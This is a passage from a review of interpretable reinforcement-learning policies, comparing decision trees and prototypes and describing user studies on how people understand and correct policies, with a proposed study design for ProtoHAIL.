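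The trees were also about as accurate as recurrent networks. In sepsis, an ordinary tree had an AUC of 86.9%, compared with 88.1% for the network. In arthritis, a combination of trees had an AUC of 94.9%, compared with 91.8% for the network. The combination handles the first treatment separately, then predicts whether doctors will switch treatments and which one they will switch to.

Because this approach bases the policy on common practice, it can't discover a better treatment that doctors rarely try. The table shows the same trade-off, since letting outcomes guide the choice raised the estimated value but reduced the effective sample size to 6.9. Matsson and colleagues suggest that prototypes may still work better where trees fit the data poorly. Their experiments measure prediction and statistical support, so a user study is needed to test whether doctors understand trees better than prototype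 patients.

### Correcting a policy

To correct a policy, a person has to notice a fault and be able to describe the change they want. In ProtoHAIL, an expert can vote on a prototype, merge it with another or split it, but can't state a rule such as "allot more capacity on Monday mornings". The feedback improved the simulated policy, but that doesn't show how well the expert understood the policy.

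*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested letting people correct a policy with written instructions, without prototypes. Thirty-four people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a policy to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations. The other half could also give written instructions and read a summary of the policy's strategy. A language model turned their instructions into the policy's structure. Everyone could test the policy from any starting position on the track and keep teaching until they were satisfied.

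The two groups' policies drove about equally fast on the training track, scoring 51.5 on average with instructions and 49.6 without. The group with instructions needed 44% less demonstration data, and its policies scored 8.1 points higher on unfamiliar tracks and 11.0 points higher when the researchers added random errors to the actions. A version with a structure but no instructions from participants did worse, so the participants' instructions made a difference.

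Some participants reused terms from the summaries. After one summary described a sharp corner as "border=1", a participant told the car to accelerate when the border value was below 0.4. A prototype trajectory doesn't provide such terms, so an expert may see that a curve looks wrong but be unable to name the quantity that should change.

But even participants who had taught a policy, read its strategy and watched it drive couldn't reliably judge how well it would drive on unfamiliar tracks. Participants who gave instructions didn't expect significantly better driving there than the others did, although their policies did drive better. People who have seen only a few prototypes may find this even harder to judge.

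### Tasks without user studies

Vamshi and Yang tested people on only one of their six tasks. In four of the others, including the walking robot, a state is a list of physical measurements, which people can't judge at a glance. *This State Looks Like That* describes prototype policies for eight control tasks as more transparent than standard policies, but matching a standard agent's performance doesn't show that people understand a prototype policy better.

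There is even less evidence for whole-trajectory prototypes. The closest test is the small maze study, in which 20 people usually picked one of the attributed trajectories as the best explanation of a move. They didn't have to predict anything. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether engineers who see ProtoHAIL's three prototypes can predict the capacity it will allot.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. One group of engineers would see the three prototypes and the first half of a service's day, then predict the ratio the policy will choose three hours later and rate their confidence. A second group would see three randomly chosen trajectories instead of the prototypes, and a third would see the average curve of each cluster with its spread. With 64 people per group, a comparison between two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

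The services should include some for which the nearest prototype suggests the wrong ratio, which can happen because ProtoHAIL's action depends on the distances to all the prototypes. If engineers with prototypes made larger errors on these services than engineers without them, and were more confident, the display would be doing harm, even if it improved predictions on average.
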